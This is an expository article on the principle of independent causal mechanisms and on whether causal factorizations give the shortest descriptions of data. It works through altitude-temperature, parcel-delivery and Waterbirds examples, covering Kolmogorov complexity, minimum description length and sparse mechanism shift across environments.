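# Independent causal mechanisms and the claim that causal factorizations are the shortest descriptions of data

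## Causal mechanisms, environments and description length

A joint probability distribution assigns a probability to every combination of values that a set of variables can take. One can split it into a product of smaller distributions in several ways, and when some variables cause others, one of these follows the order of cause and effect. Researchers in causal inference have proposed that the factors in this causal split carry no information about one another, which would make it the shortest description of the distribution.

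If, as proposed, causal mechanisms stay the same across environments and also have short descriptions, the features that remain reliable in new environments may also be the simple ones. This bears on why machine learning models often learn regularities that hold in their training data but fail elsewhere. Many researchers blame the models' tendency to learn simple regularities before complicated ones, but that tendency may not be the cause, at least in some circumstances.

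### Altitude and temperature

Take the altitude A and the average yearly temperature T of the cities in some country. Two products reproduce their joint distribution exactly:

P(A, T) = P(A) P(T | A) = P(T) P(A | T)

Each product is a factorization, and neither is mathematically better than the other. The first multiplies the distribution of altitudes by the distribution of temperatures at each altitude. The second multiplies the distribution of temperatures by the distribution of altitudes at each temperature.

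The two factorizations of the joint distribution of altitude A and temperature T differ once somebody intervenes, that is, acts on one variable from outside. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014), a collection of test cases for causal methods, includes measurements from German weather stations between 0 and 2,960 metres above sea level, where the temperature falls by roughly 1 °C per 100 metres. A thermometer lifted by a balloon shows a lower temperature, but heating a town does not change its altitude, so altitude is the cause and temperature the effect. This makes P(A)P(T | A) the causal factorization and P(T)P(A | T) the anticausal one. P(T | A) is a mechanism, meaning the conditional distribution of a variable given its direct causes. P(A) also counts as a mechanism, because altitude has no causes in the model. If the ground under every city were raised by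 500 metres, P(A) would shift and the cities would cool by about 5 °C, but P(T | A) would stay the same because the atmosphere would work as before.

The same reasoning applies to a move from one country to another. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) compares Austria with Switzerland. The distribution of altitudes, P(A), probably differs between them, but P(T | A) should be rather similar because it reflects the physics that produces temperature from altitude. To see how the anticausal factorization changes, take an invented example in which every town is either low or high. In both countries, 20 percent of low towns and 80 percent of high towns have a cool climate, but 10 percent of towns are high in the first country and 90 percent in the second. Then 26 percent of towns are cool in the first country and 74 percent in the second. By Bayes' rule, the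 chance that a cool town is high is 31 percent in the first and 97 percent in the second. The move therefore changes only P(A) in the causal factorization, but both P(T) and P(A | T) in the anticausal one.

In real data, latitude affects both altitude and temperature. Germany's mountains are in the south, which hides part of the cooling with height. In a country with its mountains in the north, temperature would appear to fall faster with altitude, so a P(T | A) estimated in Germany would hold there only approximately.

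### The principle of independent causal mechanisms

The general form of this idea is the principle of independent causal mechanisms. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen state it as the claim that the process that generates a system's variables consists of "autonomous modules that do not inform or influence each other".

The two verbs stand for separate claims. No influence means that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. If Austrians had built their towns further up the valleys, the air would still cool with height at the same rate. No information means that knowing one mechanism doesn't help in working out another. A complete register of where Austrians built their towns wouldn't help anyone work out how fast air cools with height. This second claim applies even to a single dataset in which no mechanism changes. Both claims concern only the mechanisms, so the variables may still depend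 strongly on each other, as altitude and temperature do.

In *Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms*, Parascandolo, Kilbertus and colleagues (2018) draw the first claim's most important consequence for learning. When one mechanism changes, there is no reason for the others to change, but most conditional distributions that do not follow the causal order will.

The principle is an assumption about the world, and it has exceptions. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) gives the extreme example of a virtual-reality headset, which tracks the wearer's head position and adjusts the picture to match, so the scene and the viewpoint are no longer independent. More generally, engineers or natural selection can tune the parts of a system to one another, so that one part contains information about another.

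### Causal graphs, Markov equivalence and environments

For more than two variables it helps to draw a causal graph, with a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The arrows never form a loop. The causal factorization then contains one mechanism for each variable:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | causes of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | causes of Xₙ)

This requires that no unobserved variable affects two or more of the observed ones. Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022) call that a strong assumption in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, and the latitude of German mountains illustrates why.

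Data from a single setting is often not enough to determine the direction of the causal arrows. The classical method is to test which variables are independent, and which become independent when a third is held fixed. In the chain X→Y→Z, X and Z are dependent but become independent given Y. The same is true of the reversed chain and of the fork X←Y→Z, in which Y causes both X and Z. Only the collider X→Y←Z differs, because X and Z are independent but become dependent given Y. Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent, and no independence test can distinguish them, however much data there is.

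Two variables are the hardest case because X→Y and Y→X both imply that X and Y are dependent, and there is no third variable to hold fixed. The two graphs are therefore Markov equivalent, and Marx and Vreeken (2021) note in *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* that choosing between them requires a further assumption about how the data arose. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen illustrate the practical consequences of the choice with two hypothetical genes whose activity correlates equally well with some trait of an organism. Switching off the first gene weakens the trait because that gene causes it, but switching off the second has no effect on the trait because the two only share a cause. A learner that only predicts the trait in undisturbed organisms can use either gene.

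Data from several environments provide further evidence. An environment is a setting for collecting data, and some of its mechanisms may differ from those in other settings. Perry and colleagues treat each environment as the result of interventions on some of the mechanisms in one shared causal graph. An intervention may fix a variable at a chosen value or only change the variable's conditional distribution given its causes. Austria and Switzerland are two environments that differ in the mechanism P(A). The hypothesis that a change of environment alters only a few mechanisms is called sparse mechanism shift.

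### Description length

The other source of evidence is description length, and the starting point is Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it on a fixed universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. A string of a million repetitions of "01" has low complexity because a short loop can print it. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself.

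K depends on the choice of computer, but only by a bounded amount. A program written for one machine can run on another with a translator in front of it, and the translator's length does not depend on the object being described. Most equations about K therefore hold only up to an additive constant. A difference in length between two descriptions is meaningful if it keeps growing with the size of the objects, but not if it is only a few dozen bits. K also gives a precise meaning to the claim that mechanisms share no information. They are algorithmically independent when describing them together saves no bits over describing them separately.

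No program can compute K for every object, so practical work needs a substitute. The usual one is the principle of minimum description length (MDL), and its simplest form is the two-part code. One chooses the model that minimizes

L(model) + L(data | model)

where L stands for a length in bits. The second term rests on a basic result of coding theory: an outcome to which the model gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. An outcome with probability one half costs 1 bit, and one with probability one eighth costs 3.

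Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, present this as a problem of transmission. Alice and Bob both have a set of pictures, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. For MNIST's 60,000 training pictures of handwritten digits, the labels take 199,000 bits if Alice uses no model and treats all ten digits as equally likely. She could instead train a neural network and send that first, so that Bob can predict most labels himself. But the weights of a network that does this well take more than 8.6 million bits in 32-bit format, over forty times as many as sending the labels with no model. Neural networks look like terrible descriptions of data by this measure because of the way the weights are written down.

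The prequential code avoids writing them down. Alice and Bob start with identical untrained copies of the network. Alice encodes the first label with the untrained network's prediction, both of them train their copies on that label, she encodes the second label with the updated prediction, and so on to the end. Since both perform the same updates, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) explains, Bob finishes with Alice's trained network although she never sent him a single weight. The prequential code length is the sum

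−log₂ p₀(y₁ | x₁) − log₂ p₁(y₂ | x₂) − … − log₂ pₙ₋₁(yₙ | xₙ)

in which pᵢ is the model after training on the first i items. In practice one retrains only at intervals and sends the labels in blocks. With this method Blier and Ollivier brought the MNIST labels down to 4,100 bits, about 2 percent of the cost without a model, using a network that classified 99.5 percent of the test pictures correctly.

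An example shows why a model that is quick to learn is also short. Suppose two learners predict 1,000 yes-or-no labels, and both end up giving the right label a probability of about 93 percent, so that encoding a label takes 0.1 bits. The fast learner guesses blindly for the first 100 labels, at 1 bit each, and then predicts well, for a total of 100 + 90 = 190 bits. The slow learner guesses blindly for the first 500 labels, for a total of 500 + 50 = 550 bits. If the receiver had the trained model from the start, the labels would take 100 bits in either case. The excess, 90 bits for the fast learner and 450 for the slow one, is the number of bits needed to convey the model. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) describes this excess as the area under the curve of bits per label during training and above the curve's final level.

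According to *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024), the prequential length is an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of data and model together, because a better way of compressing them may exist. It also depends on the learning procedure, so a model counts as short relative to a particular learner and whatever that learner already contains. One of the networks that Blier and Ollivier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, predicted new labels better than chance after 1,000 pictures, but it needed 5,000 before its total code length had made up for its poor early predictions.

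### Simplicity bias and the shortcut problem

Most of the worry about simple features comes from cases like that of the birds and their backgrounds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by combining photographs of birds with photographs of landscapes. The task is to label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. The training set has 4,795 images, and the breakdown in *SwordBench* (2026) is lopsided:

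| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that uses only the background gets 95 percent of the training labels right. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so the rule gets only half the labels right.

The look of the bird is an invariant feature, meaning that its relation to the label is the same in every environment considered. The background is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in training but its relation to the label changes between environments. In terms of mechanisms, P(background | kind of bird) differs between the two sets, while P(look of the bird | kind of bird) stays the same.

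Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. It reached 97.3 percent accuracy on new images mixed in the training proportions, but only 60.0 percent on the worst of the four groups. When they stopped training early, overall accuracy fell only to 93.8 percent, but accuracy on the worst group fell to 6.7 percent. That is close to the accuracy of using the background alone, which suggests that the network learns the background before the bird. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, observed this order more directly. They separated images of landbirds on land into bird and background, and tracked the network's response to each part during training. The response to the background settled much sooner. They also proved that, in an idealized network, the spurious feature dominates early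 training whenever its strength, multiplied by 2α − 1, exceeds the strength of the real feature, where α is the share of images in which background and label agree. With α at 95 percent, the background dominates if it is more than about 11 percent stronger than the bird.

The common explanation is simplicity bias, a learner's tendency to pick, among the functions that fit the data, those that are simple by some stated measure. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary that separates the classes. On datasets they designed, networks relied entirely on the simplest feature, in some cases even when the others predicted the label better. They conjectured that this extends to natural data. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues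 (2026) describe simplicity using the prequential code, in which a simple model is one that a learner acquires from few examples. Ocean texture is simple in this sense, while a learner needs more examples for feathers and claws. This is why people usually expect a preference for simplicity to favour the spurious feature, in this case the ocean texture.

The Waterbirds counts allow a rough estimate of this effect in bits. If Bob knows only the overall share of waterbirds, the training labels take about 3,750 bits. The background rule, which is wrong 5 percent of the time, reduces this to about 1,370. A model that recognized every bird perfectly could save at most those 1,370 bits, so it would give a shorter two-part code only if its description exceeded that of the background rule by less than this amount, which is about the size of 43 weights in 32-bit format. Suppose a second set is added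 with the same number and mix of birds, but with each background decided by a coin toss, and Bob knows which set each image comes from. The background does not help in the second set, so its labels take the full 3,750 bits. The bird model could now save about 5,100 bits across both sets, with a description of the same length as before.

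## The theoretical argument for a single distribution

When the environment never changes, the argument for the causal factorization assumes that mechanisms carry no information about one another. Statistical independence cannot express this assumption, because a mechanism such as P(temperature | altitude) is a single object that is the same for every town. The argument therefore uses Kolmogorov complexity, which applies to single objects.

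### Algorithmic mutual information

The algorithmic mutual information of two objects a and b is the number of bits one saves by describing them together:

I(a : b) = K(a) + K(b) − K(a, b)

where K(a, b) is the length of the shortest program that outputs both. It is also the number of bits by which the description of b shrinks for someone who already has the shortest program for a. It is zero when the objects are algorithmically independent. As before, equations and inequalities about K hold only up to an additive constant.

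Janzing and Schölkopf (2008) built a theory of causation on this quantity in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*. They assume that if two objects share a lot of information, either one influenced the other or something influenced both. If two texts match closely, for example, one author probably copied from the other, or both copied from a third. But a long match can contain little shared information. Two people who write down the same 1,000 binary digits seem to have conferred, unless the digits are the beginning of π. A short program can print those digits, so the two strings share few bits.

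For any number of objects, the assumption becomes the algorithmic Markov condition. Once one has the shortest description of an object's direct causes, nothing except the object's own effects gives further information about it. Janzing and Schölkopf proved that this is equivalent to an equation:

K(x₁, …, xₙ) = K(x₁ | causes of x₁) + … + K(xₙ | causes of xₙ)

where each term is the length of the shortest program that produces an object from the shortest description of its causes. They also derived the condition from a model of how causes work, in which a short program computes each object from its causes and an extra input, and the extra inputs share no information.

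The condition cannot distinguish cause from effect when there are only two objects, because describing a and then b given a takes K(a, b) bits, and so does describing b and then a given b. As Marx and Vreeken point out, because of this symmetry the condition can narrow the causal graph down only to its Markov equivalence class. An asymmetry appears only when the mechanisms count as objects.

### The postulate and the inequality

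Suppose X causes Y. Janzing and Schölkopf picture a source that emits values of X and a machine that turns each one into a value of Y. P(X) describes the source and P(Y | X) describes the machine. If the two descriptions share information, something, such as an engineer who built both, must connect the designs of the source and the machine. If nothing connects them, their shortest joint description is one description followed by the other.

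The general form of this claim is the algorithmic independence of conditionals, which Lemeire and Dirkx proposed in 2006:

K(P(X₁, …, Xₙ)) = K(P(X₁ | causes of X₁)) + … + K(P(Xₙ | causes of Xₙ))

Here the complexity of a distribution is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities to any requested precision. Janzing and Schölkopf require any proposed causal graph to satisfy the equation. If no graph does, they conclude that the graphs leave something out, such as a hidden common cause, biased data selection or a causal loop.

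An inequality between the two factorizations follows. By the postulate, K(P(X)) + K(P(Y | X)) equals K(P(X, Y)). The anticausal pieces also determine the joint distribution, because one only has to multiply them. A program for P(Y), a program for P(X | Y) and a short multiplication routine therefore make up a program for P(X, Y), and no such program can be shorter than K(P(X, Y)). So if X causes Y, the causal sum K(P(X)) + K(P(Y | X)) is never larger than the anticausal sum K(P(Y)) + K(P(X | Y)).

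The two sums differ by I(P(Y) : P(X | Y)), the information that the anticausal pieces share, which is counted twice when they are described separately. This difference is limited because each anticausal piece can be computed from the joint distribution. Neither piece is therefore more complex than the joint distribution, and their complexities add up to at most twice the causal sum.

### An example with ten values

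Let X be the day, from 1 to 10, that a shop sends a parcel, and let Y be the day it arrives. The shop may send any share of its parcels on any day. Each parcel arrives on the day it was sent or, with probability q, on the next day, and q is the same for all parcels.

The causal factorization needs nine numbers for P(X), because the ten probabilities add up to 1 and nine of them determine the last, and one number, q, for P(Y | X). The anticausal factorization needs ten numbers for P(Y), because parcels can arrive on eleven days. It needs nine more for P(X | Y), which give the chance that a parcel left on the day it arrived, for each arrival day from 2 to 10. Days 1 and 11 need no number, because a parcel that arrives on day 1 must have left on day 1, and one that arrives on day 11 must have left on day 10. If each number takes 10 bits, the causal description takes 100 bits and the anticausal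 one 190.

The 90 surplus bits are information that P(Y) and P(X | Y) share. Suppose 10 percent of parcels leave on day 1, 20 percent leave on day 2, and a quarter of all parcels are delayed. Then 15 percent of all parcels both leave and arrive on day 2, and 2.5 percent leave on day 1 and arrive on day 2. A parcel that arrives on day 2 is therefore six times as likely to have left that day as the day before. P(X | Y) gives this ratio, and q gives the three-to-one ratio of on-time to delayed parcels. Dividing six by three shows that the shop sent twice as many parcels on day 2 as on day 1. The same calculation for the other days recovers all of P(X), and P(X) and q together give P(Y). Given P(X | Y), obtaining P(Y) therefore takes only the 10 bits of q instead of 100.

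If someone instead chose the nineteen anticausal numbers freely, the resulting chance of a delay would almost certainly differ from day to day. The numbers produce a constant q only if P(Y) and P(X | Y) are tuned to each other, and under the postulate, such tuning is evidence against Y causing X.

The asymmetry depends on the mechanism being simple. If the chance of a delay differed for each of the ten sending days, P(Y | X) would require ten numbers. The causal total would then be nineteen, the same as the anticausal total, and the inequality would hold with equality. Independent mechanisms therefore guarantee only that the causal description is at most as long as the anticausal one. For it to be shorter, the mechanism must also follow a simpler rule than an arbitrary table of probabilities.

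The surplus of 90 bits could be smaller than the additive constant, but it grows with the number of days. With 1,000 sending days, the causal description takes 10,000 bits and the anticausal one takes 19,990, so the ratio between them is close to its maximum of two.

### Grounds for the postulate

Nobody has proved the postulate. It is a claim about which distributions occur in the world, so mathematics alone could not prove it. Its supporters have instead tried to show that violations would be strange coincidences.

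Much of this work concerns additive noise, where Y = f(X) + E and the noise E is statistically independent of X. The parcels are an example, with a delay of zero or one day as the noise. A distribution that has this form from X to Y usually does not have it from Y to X. In *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory*, Janzing and Steudel (2009) showed that for smooth distributions of this form, P(Y) is determined by P(X | Y) and two numbers, the slope of f at one point and the slope of the logarithm of Y's density at one point. The two anticausal pieces, P(Y) and P(X | Y), therefore share nearly all the information in P(Y), however complicated P(Y) is. They proved a similar result for variables with a prime number m of values arranged in a circle, where all but about 2 log₂ m bits of P(Y) are shared, or about 7 bits for eleven values. This second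 theorem requires every combination of values to have positive probability, which rules out the parcels, but the reasoning is much the same.

Janzing and Schölkopf give an example of this tuning. A switch X is on half the time, and turning it on raises the reading Y of an instrument by a fixed amount, with normally distributed noise. If the rise is large enough, the readings form two humps. In the anticausal description, the chance that the switch is on rises with the reading along an S-shaped curve. The centre of the curve has to lie midway between the humps, and its steepness has to match their distance and width. If either is wrong, the joint distribution no longer consists of two bell curves. The description of the humps therefore already contains all the information in the description of the curve.

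These results show how much coincidence a reversed causal explanation would need, but not that such coincidences are rare in nature. Janzing and Steudel assume the postulate and use it to justify a method that infers causal direction by looking for additive noise. They report that the method had produced encouraging results on real data, which gives the postulate some indirect support.

In *Conditional Independencies under the Algorithmic Independence of Conditionals*, Lemeire (2016) prefers Solomonoff's universal prior over mechanisms, which gives an object *a* of complexity K(*a*) a probability of roughly 2 to the power −K(*a*). Simple mechanisms are then quite likely, including deterministic ones, in which the effect follows from the cause with certainty. An older argument in causal inference assumes instead that nature draws the parameters of each mechanism from a continuous distribution,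 so that any exact relation between them has probability zero. That argument is too strong, because it also gives deterministic mechanisms probability zero.

Under this prior, two mechanisms are unlikely to share much information. If mechanisms a and b are drawn independently, the probability of the pair is about 2^(−K(a) − K(b)), which equals 2^(−K(a, b) − I(a : b)). The total probability of all pairs that share at least s bits is at most about 2^(−s). If arrivals were the cause in the parcel example, the two mechanisms would share 90 bits, and the chance of drawing such a pair is below one in 10²⁷, apart from a constant factor. However, the calculation assumes that the draws are independent, which is the main assumption a sceptic would question.

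A third justification comes from physics. Janzing, Chaves and Schölkopf (2015), in *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law in thermodynamics*, postulate that a system's initial state shares no information with the law that governs its changes, provided that whoever prepared the state did not know the law. It follows that the state cannot become simpler over time under a reversible law. If the final state were simpler than the initial one, one could describe the initial state briefly by giving the final state and running the law backwards, so the law would contain information about the initial state.

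For example, a typical arrangement of particles on a grid of 100 by 100 cells takes about 10,000 bits to describe. If the particles fill a block of 20 by 30 cells in one corner, the description takes little more than 9 bits, enough to give the block's width and height. An independent law can spread the block out into a typical arrangement but cannot gather a typical arrangement into the block. Some physicists have proposed treating the complexity of a state as its entropy, which would make this a version of the rule that entropy does not decrease.

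The argument extends to causal inference by treating the initial state as the cause and the final state as the effect. Over many repetitions, the initial states determine P(cause), while the law and the surroundings determine P(effect | cause). If the initial states share no information with the law and the surroundings, the two distributions share none either. For example, when particles bounce off an uneven wall, their positions before the collision contain no information about the wall's shape, but their positions afterwards do.

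This derivation replaces one independence assumption with another, although the new one also accounts for a familiar fact about heat and mixing. The derivation explicitly requires that nobody prepared the cause with the mechanism in mind. In *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation*, Ebtekar, Wang and Janzing (2025) also postulate the independence of mechanisms, and use it to show that a mildly unusual cause does not produce a highly unusual effect. They point out that someone who picks a cause for its effect can easily break this pattern.

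### Exceptions and difficulties

The idea of a true distribution's complexity raises a difficulty. A complete description of a coin's probability of landing heads is infinitely long if the digits follow no pattern, but short if the probability is 1/π. Yet it would be odd to call the second coin simpler. Janzing and Schölkopf suggest describing probabilities only to a chosen accuracy, and admit that some unease remains.

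They therefore also developed a version of the argument that uses only observations. Suppose a source always emits the same patternless string of 1,000 digits, and a machine removes 100 digits from one end or the other at random. In two runs, both inputs are the full string, and there is an even chance that one output lacks the beginning and the other lacks the end. When this happens, the second input contains 100 digits that are present in the first output but missing from the second. If the outputs were really the causes, the second input would contain no information about the first output beyond what the second output contains. Two observations are therefore enough to reject the wrong direction, without estimating any probabilities.

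Some distributions lack the asymmetry, and the best-known case is a linear relation between normally distributed variables. Let X have mean 0 and variance 1, and let Y be X plus independent normal noise of variance 1. Then Y has variance 2, and X equals half of Y plus normal noise of variance ½ that is independent of Y. The forward and backward descriptions have the same form, and each needs five numbers: a mean and a variance for the cause, and a slope, an intercept and a noise variance for the mechanism. Janzing and Steudel worked through this case and found that knowing P(X | Y) does not help describe P(Y), because one still has to state the mean and variance of Y. More data does not change this. If either the cause or the noise is not normally distributed, the symmetry disappears. Temperature falls roughly linearly with altitude, so if the relation were exactly linear, any asymmetry between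 the two would have to come from altitudes or scatter that are not normally distributed.

The causal direction can also be impossible to detect when the parameters are simple numbers. Lemeire considers a normally distributed Y that causes X, where X records only whether Y lies above some threshold. The anticausal description gives the probability that X is 1, and then the shape of Y's distribution on each side of the threshold. Only one value of that probability joins the two parts into a bell curve, so the probability and the shapes share information if the threshold is a complicated number. If the threshold is exactly the mean, the probability is one half, which takes almost no bits to state, so there is almost no information to share. Lemeire's general result is that a relation between two mechanisms counts as a violation of independence when it takes fewer bits to describe than the parameter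 it predicts.

A hidden common cause creates a different problem. Janzing and Schölkopf imagine a fixed hidden pattern of n random digits, with X and Y as two noisy copies of it made by the same process. X and Y are statistically independent, because the pattern never changes and one copy's errors reveal nothing about the other's. But P(X) and P(Y) each contain the whole pattern, so either factorization takes 2n bits, while a model that includes the hidden pattern takes n. The postulate correctly rejects both directions, but applying it this way requires knowing K(P(X, Y)), which no program can compute in general. If we compare only the two sums, they are equal here, and with other hidden causes one may be smaller even though neither variable causes the other. Feedback is a more basic problem, because if X and Y influence each other, neither factorization describes how the values arose.

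The most serious exceptions are systems that engineers or natural selection have tuned, like the virtual-reality headset. Lemeire and Steenhaut (2010), in *Inference of Graphical Causal Models*, suggest that when the descriptions of several mechanisms can be compressed together, a "meta-mechanism" may govern them. Such tuning can reverse the inequality. Suppose evolution has tuned an animal's eye so that it uses every level of response equally often. The response curve must then follow the distribution of brightness in the animal's habitat, rising steeply where brightness levels are common. Anyone who knows P(brightness) can work out P(response | brightness), so the causal description gives the same information twice. In the anticausal description, P(response) is uniform and can be described very briefly, so only P(brightness | response) needs a long description. The anticausal sum is about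 half the causal sum, and anyone relying on the inequality would wrongly conclude that the eye's response causes the brightness.

How often the postulate fails probably depends on the field. It looks safest for physical processes that nobody designed, like the cooling of air with height. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) notes that researchers have traditionally applied the principle to physical mechanisms and not to social or linguistic ones. The postulate looks less safe for language, because a writer may choose words to suit the reader, much as the eye is tuned to the light it receives.

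### Distributions and data

The inequality compares descriptions of a distribution, but a researcher has only data. Let x be the recorded list of sending days and y the list of arrival days. By the symmetry of information, the shortest program for x plus the shortest program for y given x has the same total length as the shortest program for y plus the shortest program for x given y. The best possible compression of the raw data is therefore equally good in both directions, whatever the causal structure.

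Marx and Vreeken showed how to keep the asymmetry. One has to use a two-part code in which each piece of the model has its own separate description. They proved that the expected length of such a code in the causal direction is

K(P(X)) + K(P(Y | X)) + H(P(X, Y))

where the entropy H is the average of −log₂ P(x, y), the number of bits needed to encode one pair of values with the true distribution. In the anticausal direction, the first two terms change to K(P(Y)) + K(P(X | Y)), but the entropy term stays the same. Both factorizations give each pair exactly the same probability, so they encode the data equally well. The whole difference lies in the bits for the model.

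This means that the advantage of the causal factorization does not grow with the amount of data. Suppose each parcel's pair of days takes 4 bits to encode, which is about right if a quarter of parcels are delayed and the sending days are spread fairly evenly. The totals are then:

| Parcels | Causal description (bits) | Anticausal description (bits) | Extra length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 590 | 18% |
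| 1,000 | 4,100 | 4,190 | 2.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 4,000,100 | 4,000,190 | 0.002% |

The surplus is always 90 bits, about as much as it takes to encode 22 or 23 more parcels.

The table assumes that 10 bits are enough for each number. If the probabilities have endless digits, it becomes worthwhile to state them more precisely as the sample grows, using about ½ log₂ n bits per number for n parcels. That is about 5 bits for 1,000 parcels and 10 bits for a million, so the surplus would rise from about 45 bits to 90. Janzing, Sun and Schölkopf (2009), in *Distinguishing Cause and Effect via Second Order Exponential Models*, proved a similar result for a binary variable paired with a real-valued one, where the shared information grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the sample size. But the data take a thousand times as many bits for a million parcels as for 1,000, so the surplus still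 shrinks to almost nothing as a share of the total.

Even this small advantage disappears if the description of the model may refer to the data. Suppose Alice sends Bob a very long list of arrival days before she describes P(X | Y). Bob can estimate P(Y) from the list. In this example, an exact P(Y) is compatible with at most ten values of q, and each of these fixes P(X) and therefore P(X | Y). Alice could then identify the right value in 4 bits, whereas a separate description of P(X | Y) would take 90. Marx and Vreeken warn that methods which encode a model and its data together can lose the causal asymmetry in this way. The causal factorization is the shortest only among descriptions that keep their pieces separate, since a program that uses one anticausal piece to describe the other can be just as short.

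*Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* (2026) lists two ways in which practical scores based on minimum description length depart further from the theory. They consider only a chosen class of models, and they measure the description length of a sample instead of the distribution behind it. The choice of class can therefore decide the result by itself if the class can express P(Y | X) briefly but not P(X | Y), or the reverse.

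For machine learning, the size of the surplus matters less than whether training takes it into account at all. Minimizing the average loss per example favours encoding the data in few bits, which both factorizations can do equally well. Liang, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2025) point out in *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression* that cross-entropy, the usual training loss, leaves out the length of the model. Two programs that compute the same probabilities have the same cross-entropy, even if one stores a mechanism once and reuses it while the other stores it again for every case. Training favours the causal factorization only if it also favours short models. With plenty of data from a single environment, the causal factorization saves very few bits, though the savings can add up across several environments.

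## The theoretical argument across several environments

With one environment, the causal factorization saves a fixed number of bits, and it saves nothing when the mechanism is as complicated as an arbitrary table. More environments can increase the saving, because a mechanism that stays the same needs only one description. The size of the saving depends on how many mechanisms change between environments.

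### The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis

In *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021), Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues hypothesized that a small change in a distribution is usually "sparse or local" in the causal factorization, meaning that it leaves some mechanisms unchanged. They expect the same change to alter many or all of the factors in a factorization that ignores the causal order. They trace the idea to Herbert Simon, who held that the true causal order is the one that stays the same under the right sort of intervention.

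Schölkopf and colleagues call the hypothesis a consequence of independent mechanisms in one place and only "consistent with" independence in another. The weaker wording is correct, because independence means only that a change in one mechanism does not bring about changes in the others. Several mechanisms may still change at once for separate reasons. Suppose a system has ten mechanisms, and each has a 90 percent chance of changing when the environment changes, whatever the others do. The mechanisms are independent, yet nine of them change on average, and all ten change 35 percent of the time. If the chance is 10 percent, the mechanisms are just as independent, but only one changes on average. The hypothesis therefore adds the empirical claim that mechanisms change rarely.

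The formal version that Perry and colleagues use is much weaker. It requires only that at least one mechanism change and at least one stay the same, so changes in nine of ten mechanisms would count as sparse. With two variables, this means exactly one mechanism changes.

*Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) describes the hypothesis as a main argument for the efficiency of causal models, because after a shift only parts of a causal model need adapting, while a non-causal model needs refitting as a whole.

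### Why a single change reveals the direction

Suppose X causes Y. Perry and colleagues proved that if either P(X) or P(Y | X) changes between environments, both P(Y) and P(X | Y) change. Their proof treats the environment as a third variable, E, with an arrow to every variable whose mechanism changes. P(Y) changes exactly when Y depends on E, and P(X | Y) changes exactly when X depends on E among cases with the same Y. The proof also assumes faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent only where the graph implies it, never because effects happen to cancel out.

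If P(X) changes between environments, the graph contains E→X→Y, where E is the environment. E affects Y through X, so P(Y) changes. E also affects X directly, and conditioning on Y does not block that effect, so P(X | Y) changes too. The two invented countries with different shares of high towns are an example.

If P(Y | X) changes, the graph contains E→Y←X. The environment affects Y directly, so P(Y) changes. Because Y is a collider, conditioning on it makes E and X dependent, so P(X | Y) changes even if P(X) does not. For example, a colder climate might raise the share of cool towns from 20 to 40 percent among low towns and from 80 to 90 percent among high ones, while the share of high towns stays at 10 percent. The overall share of cool towns then rises from 26 to 45 percent, and the chance that a cool town is high falls from 31 to 20 percent.

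If exactly one causal mechanism changes between environments, one factor changes in the causal factorization and two change in the anticausal one. Someone who does not know the causal direction can therefore find it by counting the changed factors in each factorization. This requires no assumption about the shape of the mechanisms, and it works even for a linear relation between normally distributed variables, where the direction cannot be identified from a single distribution.

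Faithfulness can fail. Suppose towns lie at three altitudes, and 20 percent of low towns, 50 percent of middle towns and 80 percent of high towns are cool. One country has equal numbers of each, and another has only low and high towns, in equal numbers. Half of all towns are cool in both countries, so the temperature distribution P(T) is the same although the altitude distribution P(A) differs. Each factorization then has one changed factor, so counting changed factors does not show which direction is causal. Such exact cancellations should be rare, but near-cancellations are harder to rule out in small samples.

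The count is also tied if both mechanisms change or neither does. If each mechanism independently has probability ρ of differing between two environments, exactly one differs with probability 2ρ(1 − ρ). This probability is 50 percent when ρ is 0.5, but only 18 percent when ρ is 0.1 or 0.9. Very rare changes are as unhelpful as very frequent ones, although adding environments gives more chances for exactly one mechanism to differ.

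How one compares the environments also matters. If P(X) differs between the first and second environments, and P(Y | X) between the second and third, both mechanisms vary across the pooled data, but comparing environments in pairs isolates each change. Perry and colleagues proved that, for any number of variables, the true graph never has more changing factors than another graph. They based a method called the Mechanism Shift Score on this result. Given enough environments, the true graph almost certainly has strictly fewer changing factors than any other graph in its Markov equivalence class, provided that every mechanism changes sometimes but not always.

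### The saving in bits

Description length depends on how many bits each change takes to describe, as well as on the number of changes. In the parcel example, P(X) takes 90 bits, the delay probability q takes 10, and the two anticausal pieces together take 190. Suppose the shop has branches in ten countries, each with its own sending habits, but the same carrier delivers everywhere. Only P(X) changes. The causal code describes ten versions of P(X) and one q, which takes 10 × 90 + 10 = 910 bits. Both anticausal pieces change from country to country, so the anticausal code takes 10 × 190 = 1,900 bits.

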